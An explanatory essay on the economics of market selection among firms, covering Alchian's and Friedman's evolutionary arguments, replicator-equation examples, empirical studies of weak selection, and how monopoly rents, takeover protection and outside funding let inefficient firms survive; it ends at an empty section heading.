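# How market power, bailouts and soft budget constraints weaken market selection among firms

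## How markets select among firms, and how strongly

Market selection is the process by which competition makes some firms grow and others shrink or close, depending on how they perform. The idea borrows from evolutionary biology. Firms differ in what they do and how well they do it, and customers, lenders and investors choose some over others. Over time, the surviving firms come to look well suited to their surroundings, even if nobody planned it. Economists have used the idea to explain how an economy becomes more productive, and to defend theories that treat firms as if they calculated their best course of action exactly.

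Market selection depends on performance having consequences. A monopolist, a firm whose bank keeps renewing loans it cannot repay, and a firm that a government will rescue can all perform badly for longer than competition would otherwise allow. How much this protection matters depends on how strongly markets select without it, and measured selection is much weaker than most of the theory assumed.

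### The argument and its first critics

The modern form of the argument grew out of a dispute about how businesses set prices. From 1939 onwards, economists disagreed over whether managers weigh the cost of one more unit against the income from it, as textbooks assumed, or follow a rule of thumb based on their full costs. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois 2008) traces how Armen Alchian, an economist at UCLA and the RAND Corporation, a military research organisation, came to think that both sides had missed the point.

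Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, started from the observation that under uncertainty every action has a spread of possible outcomes. Firms therefore can't follow the instruction to "maximise profit", because they don't know in advance which action will do it. But economists can observe which firms end up with a profit. Those firms survive, whatever reasoning led to the profit, and firms that make losses disappear.

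Alchian imagines travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be without knowing the travellers' reasons. If the petrol stations move to a different road, the traffic pattern changes even though no traveller has changed course. Survival can also depend heavily on luck. In a thought experiment that Alchian took from the mathematician Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the score first returns to level. After ten years, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing. So a firm's survival for a hundred years does not prove skill unless one also knows how many firms started out.

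In this account, a firm has to do better only than its actual competitors, so an inefficient firm can survive if its competitors are even less efficient. It also needs only to avoid losses. Alchian warned that economists may be expecting too much if they think surviving firms will converge on the best possible behaviour.

In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that a firm prospers when its decisions happen to maximise returns and loses resources when they do not, whether those decisions come from habit, chance or anything else. He concluded that economists may assume that firms maximise returns, because natural selection among firms makes the assumption a good summary of the conditions for survival. The introduction to a 2017 journal issue, *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, calls this the extreme form of the argument and quotes its central passage. In that passage Friedman briefly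 mentions an exception. He wrote that a losing business "can be kept in existence only by the addition of resources from outside". Bailouts, subsidies and loans that the lender does not expect to recover all add resources from outside, so his argument gives no reason to assume that firms receiving them are well adapted.

Stephen Enke, another early defender of the argument, thought in 1951 that in the long run only firms that had almost or completely optimised would earn enough to survive. But he limited this to firms that compete actively "rather than constituting a number of isolated monopolies" (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). Between them, the argument's early supporters had accepted that it does not apply where firms are monopolies or have outside money.

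The economist Edith Penrose attacked the biological analogy in 1952. She argued that an explanation by analogy works only if the two processes have enough in common, and that firms differ from organisms in an important way because people run them with purposes. An account that ignores the businessman's search for profit therefore omits a main cause of what firms do. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, highlights a political side of her objection that later readers mostly ignored. Penrose wrote that talk of natural laws surrounds the growth of firms with an "aura of 'naturalness' and even inevitability" and distracts from questions of ethics and public policy. Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on the biological analogy, which he had added because readers of a draft found it helpful.

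That reply seems right as far as it goes. The claim that loss-making firms run out of money needs no biology. But a version of Penrose's worry remains, because which firms run out of money depends partly on decisions made by particular people, such as a minister, a bank's credit committee or a competition authority. An observer who treats survival as the result of a natural process will overlook those decisions. *A Tale of Two Classics* makes a related criticism from within evolutionary theory. Biologists distinguish the hypothesis that a trait is an adaptation from evidence that it is one, since traits can persist for many other reasons, but Friedman treated a hypothesis of this kind as established without testing it.

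In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), Sidney Winter asked what conditions would have to hold for an evolutionary process to produce the behaviour of profit-maximising firms. His question makes Friedman's claim conditional, and the conditions can be checked.

### What selection requires

Markets select among firms through two channels. Better firms grow faster and gain market share, and worse firms close. Protection can block either channel. A government that keeps a failing manufacturer open blocks exit, but the manufacturer may still lose customers year after year. A cheap loan that pays for a weak firm's expansion interferes with selection through growth, even if the firm was never close to failing.

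The traits that competition rewards also have to last. If a firm's costs this year did not help predict its costs next year, the firms that grew this year would have no lasting advantage, and the market as a whole would not improve. Genes preserve traits in biology, and Alchian proposed that imitation does so among firms, which copy what successful firms appear to have in common and sometimes innovate by copying badly. Winter (1968), in *Toward a Neo-Schumpeterian Theory of the Firm*, instead looked inside the firm, listing "existing patterns of routine activity" among the attributes that make it a significant entity. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, then simulated firms with certain capabilities and decision rules at any given time, in which the most profitable firms tend to drive the others out of business.

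According to Fontanelli's (2023) survey, *Theories of market selection*, productivity gaps between firms are large and exceptionally persistent. This suggests that firms have lasting differences, as selection requires. But if competition were removing weaker firms at any appreciable speed, gaps that wide should not last so long.

The remaining requirement, which protection undoes, is that firms' fitness come from their efficiency. Selection improves an economy's use of resources only to the extent that it does. Fitness is a firm's tendency to survive and grow in its actual surroundings, whatever the cause, and efficiency is how much the firm produces from its inputs. A firm can be fit because its customers find it troublesome to switch, because it got a good site early, or because someone else pays its losses. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes William Barnett's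 model of what he called compensatory fitness, in which large organisations have institutional advantages that protect them from failure, while small ones must be strong competitors to survive. Among the survivors, the large ones should therefore be weaker competitors than their survival suggests, and Barnett found that they were.

A protected firm can thus be fit without being efficient, which is consistent with evolutionary reasoning. "Relaxation of selection" can describe any arrangement that weakens the link between a firm's efficiency and its survival or growth.

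### The replicator equation

Evolutionary economists usually write the growth channel as a replicator equation, a formula from mathematical biology in which a firm's market share grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the market average. With s for a firm's share and f for its fitness, here its growth rate:

dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ (fᵢ − f̄), where f̄ = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

The average f̄ has to weight each firm by its share. Adding the equation up over all firms then gives f̄ − f̄ = 0, so one firm's gain is another's loss and the shares always sum to one. (Some authors, among them Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, print the formula with a plain average over firms. With that version the shares can drift above or below a total of one.)

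When the same idea is applied in yearly steps, a firm's share next year equals its share this year times (1 + its growth rate), divided by (1 + the average growth rate). Suppose two firms each have half the market, and the better one grows at 10% a year and the weaker one at 4%. In the first year the average is 7%, so the better firm's share becomes 0.5 × 1.10 / 1.07, or 51.4%. In the second year the average is slightly higher, because the better firm now has more weight in it, and that firm's share reaches 52.8%. After ten years its share is about 64%.

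Now suppose a supporting organisation (a government, bank, investor or parent company that covers losses) adds 4 percentage points to the weaker firm's annual growth. The weaker firm then grows at 8% a year, and the better firm's share after ten years is only about 55%. Support worth 6 points makes the two growth rates equal and stops selection. With 8 points, the better firm loses share.

| Share of the better firm after | No support | 4 points | 6 points | 8 points |
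|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 51.4% | 50.5% | 50% | 49.5% |
| 5 years | 57.0% | 52.3% | 50% | 47.7% |
| 10 years | 63.7% | 54.6% | 50% | 45.5% |
| 20 years | 75.4% | 59.1% | 50% | 41.1% |

Without support, the better firm takes about 39 years to reach 90% of the market, but it takes about 120 years if its rival receives 4 points of support. The weaker firm need not be close to failure for this to happen, and both firms grow in absolute terms.

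The equation also shows how much protection reduces efficiency growth. If each firm's efficiency stays fixed, the market's average efficiency changes only because market shares move. Its rate of change equals the share-weighted covariance between efficiency and fitness, which measures how far efficient firms are also the fast-growing ones. Variation in fitness that is unrelated to efficiency adds nothing to this covariance. In the example, 4 points of support cut the initial rate of improvement by two thirds, 6 points cut it to zero, and 8 points make average efficiency fall, although the process is still formally selection.

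If the simple equation runs long enough, one firm ends up with the whole market. Fontanelli notes that evolutionary models avoid this by letting firms keep learning, so a lagging firm can improve before it disappears. The example leaves out learning, entry by new firms and luck, so its percentages should not be read as forecasts. It shows how small a subsidy to growth can be, relative to the gap between firms, and still make selection very slow. Measurements are needed to determine whether real gaps are closer to 6 points or to 1.

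### How strong selection is in ordinary markets

Dosi and colleagues tested both channels on a sample of American firms that started in 2004, following them until 2011. The data come from the Kauffman Firm Survey, which covers services as well as manufacturing and, because it tracks firms from birth, includes those that later failed. Using 863 firms, the researchers estimated how much of the variation in sales growth they could attribute to profitability (operating profit as a share of revenue) and how much to labour productivity (value added per employee), each relative to the firm's industry. They divided up the explained variation with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a variable's contribution over every possible order of adding the variables to the model.

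Among new American firms, profitability accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in growth and productivity for 19% to 21%. Nearly all of productivity's share came from changes in productivity, while its level explained about 0.1% (the paper's text gives 0.8%, but its tables do not). Growth had a positive association with current productivity and a negative one of nearly the same size with the previous year's, so the two almost cancel when a firm's productivity is steady. The replicator equation is about levels. It predicts that a firm with higher fitness than its rivals will keep growing faster for as long as it stays ahead, but on this evidence the more productive firms barely did.

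The larger figure may also not measure selection, because revenue enters both sides of the regression, through sales growth (the change in revenue) and value added (revenue minus bought-in inputs). If a firm's orders jump and it takes a year to hire, its sales growth and value added per employee rise together, and the growth causes the rise in productivity. Dosi and colleagues accept that such feedback would inflate their estimates, which they treat as upper bounds.

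Selection can matter even when it explains a small share of the variance in growth, because yearly growth rates are very noisy, and noise partly averages out while a steady advantage accumulates. Suppose the two firms in the worked example also had random shocks to growth with a standard deviation of 30 points a year. The 6-point gap would then explain only about 1% of the variation, yet the better firm would still be ahead after ten years in roughly two cases out of three. The size of the effect is therefore worth examining separately. In the comparison across firms, the estimate implies that a firm twice as productive as another grew about 2 points faster a year, and the estimate is only just distinguishable from zero. Ordinary selection on growth, at least among these firms, is therefore about as slow as in the example after the weaker firm receives 4 points of support, which also leaves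 a 2-point gap.

Exit fit the theory better, although it depended on the level of a firm's productivity and not on recent changes in it. In a given year, 9.1% of firms in the bottom fifth for productivity closed, compared with 4.3% in the top fifth. If firms stayed in the same fifth for eight years, 46% of the bottom group and 71% of the top group would survive. About 53% of closures came from the bottom two fifths of firms, but 29% came from the top two. Productivity explained about 6% of the variation in exit. Profitability explained under 1%, and its effect was not statistically significant. The year, the industry and the state in which a firm operated together explained around 40%. The owner's age, education and experience and the number of owners, when added to the analysis, explained about 11%, more than productivity did.

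The strength of selection varied across industries and firms. Changes in productivity explained about 17% of growth in concentrated industries and 20% in less concentrated ones, a modest difference that is consistent with market power weakening selection. The gap was larger between high-tech firms (11%) and low-tech firms (20%). Dosi and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that innovative projects take years to pay off and that credit keeps innovative firms going until their products reach the market, which is a benign use of outside resources. They also report stronger selection in services than in manufacturing, but that comparison is hard to trust because the two labels seem to be swapped in the relevant table. The manufacturing row has 2,930 observations, while the paper elsewhere counts only 528 for manufacturing.

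These are tiny businesses, with a median of two employees. Their owners can often choose whether to take income as pay or as profit, which may be part of why profitability predicts so little. The numbers therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for large corporations. But the earlier regressions that Dosi and colleagues review, which mostly cover established manufacturers, give broadly similar results. In French and Italian data for 1991 to 2004, productivity and profitability explained roughly 3% to 5% of the variation in growth. In Chinese data for 1998 to 2007, productivity explained 15% to 20% and profitability about 5%. In a study of France, Germany, Britain and the United States, productivity explained 14% to 19%. In both that study and the Chinese data, the explanatory power of productivity came mainly from changes in productivity. In all of these studies, unidentified fixed characteristics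 of individual firms explained more than either productivity or profitability. Studies also disagree about whether profitability is positively or negatively related to growth. Those of Swedish and British firms found a positive relation, several French studies found none, and one of young South Korean firms found a negative relation.

A different method gives similar results. Economists can split an industry's productivity growth into the part that comes from firms improving internally and the part that comes from market share moving towards more productive firms, with entry and exit counted separately. The part due to shifting shares is usually positive but small, and some studies of Britain, Canada and the United States find it negative. Fontanelli summarises this work as showing that selection plays a residual role and that industries become more productive mainly because firms learn.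 Retailing is a partial exception, because the entry of new shops and the closure of old ones contribute a lot to its productivity growth.

One of the American studies with a negative figure, by Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson in 2008, bears on the difference between fitness and efficiency. Most measures of productivity count output in money, so a plant that charges high prices looks efficient. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson studied producers of nearly uniform goods for which they could observe physical quantities and prices separately. They found that survival depends on profitability, which reflects the demand a plant faces as well as its efficiency. Plants with high physical productivity tended to charge lower prices, so measures in money understated their advantage. The Kauffman results have the same problem because they use value added per employee, a money measure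 that may partly reflect pricing power.

Selection may look weak because researchers have measured it at the wrong scale. A one-digit industry category groups together firms that never compete for the same customer. Uwe Cantner and colleagues studied a single narrow market, compact cars in Germany, and measured fitness by the cars' characteristics and prices. They found that market shares moved as a replicator equation predicts. This is a fair objection to the broadest claims of weak selection, but it concerns products, and a car maker can lose share with one model and survive on its other business.

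Because market selection is weak even without protection, a critic of bailouts cannot assume that competition would have removed an inefficient firm promptly; quite possibly the firm would have lasted for years. But weak selection is also easy to cancel. If doubling a firm's productivity raises its growth by something like 2 points a year, then a subsidy, a cheap loan or a captive customer base that raises its rival's growth by the same amount is enough to wipe out the advantage.

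### Why selection can fail without any protection

Some of the weakness in market selection would exist even without monopoly or rescues. Theorists who took up Winter's question found several ways in which good decisions can fail to lead to survival in an unprotected market.

One problem with Friedman's argument that selection rewards profit maximisation is that the firms that make the most money for their owners are not the most likely to survive. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner published the central result in 1999, and Blume and Easley explain how it works. A firm earns random profits, and its owners decide each period how much to leave in the business and how much to withdraw as dividends. Owners who maximise the expected present value of their dividends limit the firm's reserves, because past some point they value money in hand more than extra safety. With limited reserves, a long enough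 run of losses will bankrupt the firm, and such a run will eventually come. A firm that hoards more cash than serves its owners has better odds of survival, so in the long run selection by survival favours something other than profit maximisation.

Price changes can also disrupt selection for profit maximisers. Nelson and Winter showed that profit maximisers take over when prices stay fixed and every firm has access to the same technology, since one way of operating is then always best. But real prices respond to what firms do. If one group of firms uses a lot of labour and another uses a lot of energy, cheap labour lets the first group earn more, reinvest and expand. Its expansion pushes up wages, and the advantage passes to the second group. Nelson and Winter saw that the ranking of decision rules might depend on market conditions, but did not work out the consequences for a whole economy.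 Blume and Easley did so in a 2002 paper. They found that if the economy settles into a steady state, only profit maximisers remain. But it may not settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones in the meantime.

Slow competition and luck can also weaken selection. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes simulations by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison in which competition among organisations took a very long time to approach its end state, and weaker strategies that became established early often survived permanently. In a model by Jerker Denrell and colleagues, performance depends on skill and on luck, which carries over from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme. Over time, outstanding results come increasingly from luck, and selection can eventually favour less skilled firms. This goes further than Alchian's example of the coin-tossing Parisians,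 because the survivors may be worse than average.

Finally, the early argument assumed that a loss-making firm eventually exhausts its own reserves and that nobody will lend it more. Whether that holds depends on the firm's lenders and investors. Blume and Easley point out that if a full set of financial markets exists and every investor has accurate expectations, a firm that fails to maximise profit never raises capital at all, so selection is instant and trivial. If some investors are wrong about a firm, it can keep operating until their money runs out. When markets are complete and everyone is equally patient, mistaken investors lose their wealth to better-informed ones. With incomplete markets the reverse can happen. Optimists bid up the price of the assets they like, better-informed investors respond to the high prices by saving less, and the optimists' share of wealth grows. A firm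 with such backers can keep losing money for a long time, even without monopoly power or government support.

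## Monopoly profits as a cushion for inefficient firms

A firm that loses money depends on its investors to keep funding it. Market power is the ability to hold price above cost without losing most customers. A firm that has it can be inefficient without losing money, because its customers pay for the inefficiency through higher prices.

Suppose the best-run firm in an industry could make a product for 70 a unit, including an ordinary return to investors. If a protected firm can charge 100, it can waste up to 30 a unit before it makes a loss. If new rivals push the price down to 75, it can waste only 5. The gap between the price and the lowest attainable cost sets the upper limit on both the firm's rent, or profit above what would keep its resources in their present use, and its slack, the amount by which its costs exceed the lowest attainable.

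The price also determines how many firms are at risk of closing. Here are the profits per unit of three firms with different costs:

| Price | Firm with costs of 72 | Firm with costs of 85 | Firm with costs of 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | 15 | 2 |
| 90 | 18 | 5 | −8 |
| 75 | 3 | −10 | −23 |

At a price of 100 all three firms survive, so their costs don't help to predict which will close. The most efficient firm could still use its higher profits to take market share from the others, but not if market power comes from distance or from customers who find it hard to switch. Past monopoly profits can also protect a firm after competition arrives. If the middle firm saves its profit of 15 a unit for ten years and the price then drops to 75, its savings will cover losses of 10 a unit for another fifteen years, ignoring interest and assuming constant output.

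### Why a firm would waste its own profits

Monopoly profits can keep a wasteful firm in business, but its owners would still be richer without the waste. The British economist John Hicks suggested in 1935 that the people running a monopoly may prefer comfort to maximizing profit: "The best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." In 1966 Harvey Leibenstein introduced the term X-efficiency for how close a firm comes to getting the most out of its inputs. He thought that firms with few competitors had more X-inefficiency, the shortfall from that maximum, because they were less motivated to reduce costs.

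X-inefficiency differs from the harm textbooks usually attribute to monopoly, that a high price leads customers to buy too little. Suppose a monopolist with a unit cost of 70 charges 100 and sells 1,000 units, when it would have sold 1,200 at a price of 70. The usual estimate of the loss from the high price is half of 30 × 200, or 3,000. If slack adds 10 to the cost of each unit, the waste on the 1,000 units is 10,000. Slack can therefore do more damage than the high price, because it raises the cost of every unit the firm makes.

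George Stigler objected in 1976 that "motivation" was not an economic explanation. A monopolist who wastes a dollar loses a dollar, just as a competitive firm does, so both should have the same incentive to cut costs. Backus (2019), in *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, reviews the explanations economists have since proposed for why a monopolist might try less hard. Most start from owners' inability to fully observe what their managers do. If several firms face the same conditions, owners can compare their managers' results with those of rivals, which makes poor management easier to detect. Competition also makes bankruptcy more likely, so managers who fear for their jobs have less room to shirk.

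Competition can also strengthen a firm's incentive to cut costs when its owners and managers have no conflict of interest. When customers switch easily, a firm that cuts its costs can lower its price and win business from others, which makes cost-cutting more profitable. But a firm in a crowded market also sells less, so it saves on fewer units. In a 2003 model by Michael Raith, the first effect is larger once firms have had time to enter and leave the market.

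Theory alone, however, does not settle whether competition reduces slack. Giroud and Mueller (2009) note in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* that Oliver Hart showed in 1983 how it could, David Scharfstein showed in 1988 how easily that result could be reversed, and later models have mostly been ambiguous.

### Removing weak plants or improving all of them

Researchers have often found that firms in more competitive markets are more productive. This could happen because competition removes weak firms, which is selection, or because it makes existing firms work better. Suppose the three firms in the table produce equal amounts, so that their average cost is 85. If the weakest closes, the average falls to 78.5. If all three stay open and each cuts its costs by 6.5, the average also falls to 78.5. Someone who sees only the averages can't tell which happened.

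Ready-mix concrete starts to harden in the truck, so plants mainly serve nearby building sites, and the United States has hundreds of local markets for nearly the same product. In *Market Structure and Productivity*, Syverson (2004) compared markets where plants are close together, and builders can easily switch supplier, with markets where plants are far apart. Plants in dense markets had higher average and minimum productivity, and their productivity varied less, as one would expect if competition drove out the least productive plants. In a companion paper, *Local Competition, Product Substitutability, and Prices* (2004), Syverson found that average and maximum prices were also lower in dense markets, so plants there had less of a cushion.

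Syverson's model gave each plant a fixed level of productivity, so competition could raise average productivity only by removing plants. He acknowledged that competition probably also reduced slack, but left others to measure the relative size of the two effects. Backus (2020) set out to do so using about 7,400 observations of concrete plants from the 1982, 1987 and 1992 manufacturing censuses. The censuses recorded output in cubic yards rather than dollars, so price differences did not distort the measure of output.

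The number of plants in a market partly depends on their productivity, since a very efficient plant may discourage others from opening nearby. Backus therefore used building permits and local spending on roads to isolate differences in plant density that came from demand. Plants were about 4% more productive in a market one standard deviation denser than another, which means roughly 2.3 times as many plants per square mile. The effect is modest, about a seventh of the standard deviation in productivity among plants.

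To separate the two explanations, Backus modelled the decision to close. In the model, a plant observes its productivity in one period and then decides whether to stay open for the next, so survival depends on past productivity. After accounting for past productivity, any remaining relation between competition and current productivity must come from changes inside plants. With about 2.7 times as many plants per square mile, productivity was 4.6% higher because of changes inside plants and 0.5% higher because of selection. The selection figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. (Backus describes these as the effects of doubling the number of plants, but the coefficients imply about 3.2% and 0.3% for a doubling.)

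Two further tests had similar results. The estimated effect of competition on productivity was about as large at the 90th percentile of the productivity distribution as at the 10th. If competition worked mainly by removing weak plants, it would raise the bottom of the distribution and leave the top almost unchanged. Productive plants also did not have a detectably larger advantage in market share in more competitive markets.

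The main estimate depends on the strong assumption that plants do not make choices that affect how their underlying productivity develops. The comparison of percentiles needs fewer assumptions, but it shows only that selection can't be the whole explanation. About a third of the plants disappeared between one census and the next, and earlier work had found that less productive plants were more likely to close. Backus finds that differences in competition did not change this process enough to explain the differences in productivity, not that selection was absent.

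In these markets, competition mostly changed how firms operated. Like the productivity breakdowns described earlier, this fits poorly with the evolutionary account, in which competition works by sorting firms. If the result holds more widely, market power does harm mainly by making ordinary firms worse, and less by letting especially bad firms survive.

### Iron ore after a century of protection

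The concrete study compares markets with more and less competition. Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, examined an industry that went from almost no outside competition to a threat of extinction within a few years. For nearly a century, mines in Minnesota and elsewhere near the Great Lakes were the only suppliers of iron ore to the region's steelmakers. Distance protected them. A Brazilian mine would sell in Chicago only if it earned more there, after shipping, than it did in Europe, so local mines could charge up to

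price in Europe + (shipping cost to Chicago − shipping cost to Europe)

before imports became attractive. Figures from 1994, the only year for which Schmitz had all the numbers from one source, show how much room this gave them. Brazilian ore pellets sold for $38.03 a ton in Europe, and shipping cost $6.50 to Europe and $24.35 to Chicago. The ceiling was therefore $55.88, or 47% above the European price.

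In the early 1980s, steel production collapsed on both sides of the Atlantic, and the European price of iron ore fell with it. By one industry estimate, Brazilian pellets delivered to Chicago cost over 20% more than local pellets in the late 1970s and over 20% less a few years later. The local mines had little influence over steel production, so the episode resembled the sudden removal of a tariff.

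Output per hour in Minnesota's pellet mines showed little trend during the 1970s, but by 1987 it was more than twice its 1980 level. In Canada, output for a given combination of labour, materials and equipment rose by 48% between 1981 and its peak later in the decade. Improvements within mines accounted for at least 73% of Minnesota's gain in every year, while closures never accounted for more than 7% and usually contributed nothing. The first mine to close, Butler, had been close to average productivity in 1980.

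Most of the improvement came from changes in work rules. Before the crisis, machine operators were not allowed to make simple repairs to their own machines. They had to wait for repair workers, who were divided into nearly 30 job classifications, each limited to its own tasks. This required extra staff and left machines idle. Studies by the mines found that they could cut two repair jobs for every five operators allowed to maintain their machines. At the largest Minnesota mine, repair staff fell from about half of the workforce to a quarter.

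New technology explains little of the mines' gain. Investment relative to output was at a record low, and the Australian and Brazilian iron ore industries, which faced little new pressure, improved little over the same period. American steelmakers adopted far more new technology in the 1980s than the ore mines did, yet their labour productivity rose by only 63%, while the mines' rose by 103%. Schmitz attributes the difference to the mines' greater threat of closure, since nobody doubted that some form of the American steel industry would survive.

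The owners had not kept all of the rent. Local towns charged a tax on each ton that came to about 10% of a mine's value, and the steelworkers' union had won attractive pay and conditions. Schmitz found little information about what managers and owners received. A new local mine would have had to deal with the same towns and union, so it could not easily have undercut the old ones. Inland Steel opened a mine in Minnesota in the late 1970s under essentially the same contract and taxes. Adding rivals therefore may not remove slack if they all have to buy from the same powerful suppliers.

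Some of the costs that the crisis removed were transfers rather than waste. A tax that pays for a town's schools raises a mine's costs without wasting labour or materials. Idle machines are wasteful, and there is strong evidence that competition reduced this kind of waste at these mines. It is less clear how far the result applies elsewhere, because the mines had been protected for unusually long and then faced closure. A smaller threat might have produced a much smaller response.

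### Takeover as a second line of discipline

Even a monopolist's managers may have to worry about losing control of the firm. Suppose a firm sells at 100 a unit and has costs of 95, but could cut them to 70. Investors will value its shares on a profit of 5 a unit. A buyer who could make that cut would earn 30, so it could offer shareholders more than the current share price and still gain. If the firm's managers oppose the purchase, it is a hostile takeover. A hostile takeover removes the managers but can leave the firm and its market power intact, so it discourages inefficiency without necessarily lowering prices.

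Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed business combination laws, which made hostile takeovers harder. Once a bidder's stake exceeded a certain size, the laws barred mergers and large asset sales between the bidder and the firm for three to five years, unless the firm's board had agreed beforehand. Many bidders in the 1980s planned to repay their loans by selling parts of the firms they bought, and the laws blocked those sales.

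Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study how managers behave when they have less to fear. The laws applied to firms incorporated in a state, wherever their factories were, so they could compare two factories in New York, one owned by a firm incorporated in Delaware and the other by a firm incorporated in California, before and after Delaware passed its law. Both factories faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware firm was newly protected.

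After the laws passed, wages in protected firms rose by about 1% for production workers and about 4% for white-collar workers. The chance that a firm would close or sell a given plant fell by about 2 percentage points from an average of 9% a year. The rate at which firms opened or bought plants also fell by about 2 points, from nearly 7%. Productivity fell by just over one percentile in the industry ranking, and return on capital fell by 0.8 percentage points.

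Protected firms did not grow, apart from employing more office staff, which suggests that their unsupervised managers were not building empires by expanding for the sake of size. The managers seemed to avoid both closing old plants and starting new ones, as in Hicks's quiet life. If so, protection also weakens selection inside the firm, because managers become slower to close poor plants.

Giroud and Mueller asked whether competition could substitute for the threat of takeover. They measured competition with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, which equals 1 for a monopoly. In a sample of 10,960 firms from 1976 to 1995, return on assets fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points after states passed laws restricting takeovers, from a typical level of 7.4%. It fell by 1.5 points in the most concentrated fifth and by only 0.1 points in the least concentrated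 fifth. Wages, overheads and the cost of supplies rose only in concentrated industries. This suggests that takeover threats matter mainly where weak competition gives firms a cushion.

The laws may not have changed much, which would weaken these findings as evidence for the theory. By the time most of the laws passed, firms already had a stronger defence called the poison pill. The board issues rights to every shareholder except the bidder, which dilutes the bidder's stake and makes the takeover prohibitively expensive. Delaware's courts approved the pill in 1985, three years before the state passed its business combination law. A board can usually adopt a pill within a day, so even a firm without one can use this defence when a bid arrives.

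Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, found that controlling for other takeover laws, firms' own defences and court decisions substantially changed the conclusions of nine earlier studies. Their 2015 draft, *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, describes a particularly serious problem with studies starting in 1976, which counted some of the most protected years as unprotected. Until a Supreme Court decision in 1982, earlier takeover laws in 38 states had given managers very strong protection. With the additional controls, business combination laws no longer had a statistically significant effect on four of the seven outcomes examined, including return on assets.

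*State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* (Baker, 2023) raised a more general statistical problem. Because states passed their laws in different years, the usual method sometimes compares newly protected firms with firms that were already protected, which can distort the estimate if a law's effect changes over time. Using methods designed to avoid this problem, Baker found little evidence that the laws had any consistent effect on firms. Researchers have also tested the same laws repeatedly, and Karpoff and Wittry counted 81 papers that relied on takeover laws of this generation. If the laws did nothing and each paper ran a single test at the usual 5% threshold, about four would still find an effect by chance. *Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2023) found that many published results about business combination laws do not hold up after correcting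 for this repeated testing.

Bertrand and Mullainathan checked the timing of their effects and mostly found that they appeared after the laws and then grew. The result for new plants is less reassuring because, in the year before a law passed, the affected firms opened significantly more plants than the comparison would predict. Some of the later decline in openings may therefore have been a return to normal.

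The estimates from these studies therefore deserve little weight, including the contrast between concentrated and competitive industries, which relies on the same laws. But the criticism leaves open whether takeover threats work. If poison pills had already blocked hostile bids, the laws changed little, and studying them can't reveal how managers would behave under a real threat. The concrete and iron ore studies are better evidence that competition reduces slack, and neither depends on takeover law.

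### When concentration is the result of selection

Giroud and Mueller treat concentrated industries as uncompetitive, but Harold Demsetz argued in 1973 that an industry may be concentrated because its best firms outcompeted the others. He reasoned that if large firms in concentrated industries were colluding to keep prices high, small firms in those industries should benefit too. He found that large firms earned more in concentrated industries but small ones did not, which suggests that the large firms had lower costs.

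The replicator equation of evolutionary theory ends in monopoly, and Fontanelli notes that stronger competitive pressure naturally leads to concentration in evolutionary models generally. More competition can also reduce the number of firms in a standard model without evolution. In the one he describes, each firm sells its own variety of a product, and σ measures how easily buyers switch between varieties. The price is σ/(σ − 1) times the cost of making one more unit, and the number of firms is proportional to 1/σ. If σ rises from 5 to 10, the markup over that cost falls from 25% to 11%, and the number of firms halves.

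David Autor and colleagues updated Demsetz's argument in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020). They found that sales had become more concentrated in most American industries since the early 1980s, and that productivity and patenting tended to grow faster in the industries where concentration rose most. The share of income going to workers fell mainly because sales shifted to large firms where that share was already low, while the share at the typical firm changed little. This looks more like successful firms taking over markets than like established firms growing lax behind barriers to entry.

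So the number of competitors is a poor measure of how protected a firm is. But Demsetz's argument explains where a rent came from, not how the firm behaves later. Suppose a firm wins a market because its unit costs are 70 and its rivals' are 100. It can charge just under 100 and earn almost 30 a unit. At first that margin reflects efficiency. If the rivals leave and new ones find it hard to enter, the firm's costs can drift up to 90 without threatening its survival, so strong selection early on can weaken selection later.

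### Rents that pay for innovation

Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that the competition that matters most comes from new products and methods, and that large firms with some market power may be well placed to develop them. Research costs money long before it earns any, and a firm whose rivals immediately copy its inventions can't recover the cost. Some spending that a firm doesn't need to survive this year may therefore make it more productive ten years later.

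Philippe Aghion and colleagues tried to reconcile this with the quiet life in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005). They compared British industries from 1973 to 1994, measuring competition by how thin profit margins were and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition. They argue that firms with similar technology innovate to get ahead of each other, and do so more when competition is fierce. A firm that has fallen behind innovates to catch up, but fierce competition reduces the profit it can expect from catching up, which weakens its incentive to innovate. As competition increases, this second effect comes to outweigh the first.

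The inverted U may not be general. When Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis with American data in 2013, he found a mildly negative relation between competition and innovation instead. Even if the original result holds, it is only a limited defence of market power, because more competition increases innovation on the low-competition side of the curve. The iron ore mines seem to have been on that side. They had been protected for decades, yet their productivity barely changed in the ten years before the crisis, when much of the rent went to local taxes, favourable pay and inefficient work rules.

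### Evidence on markups and turnover

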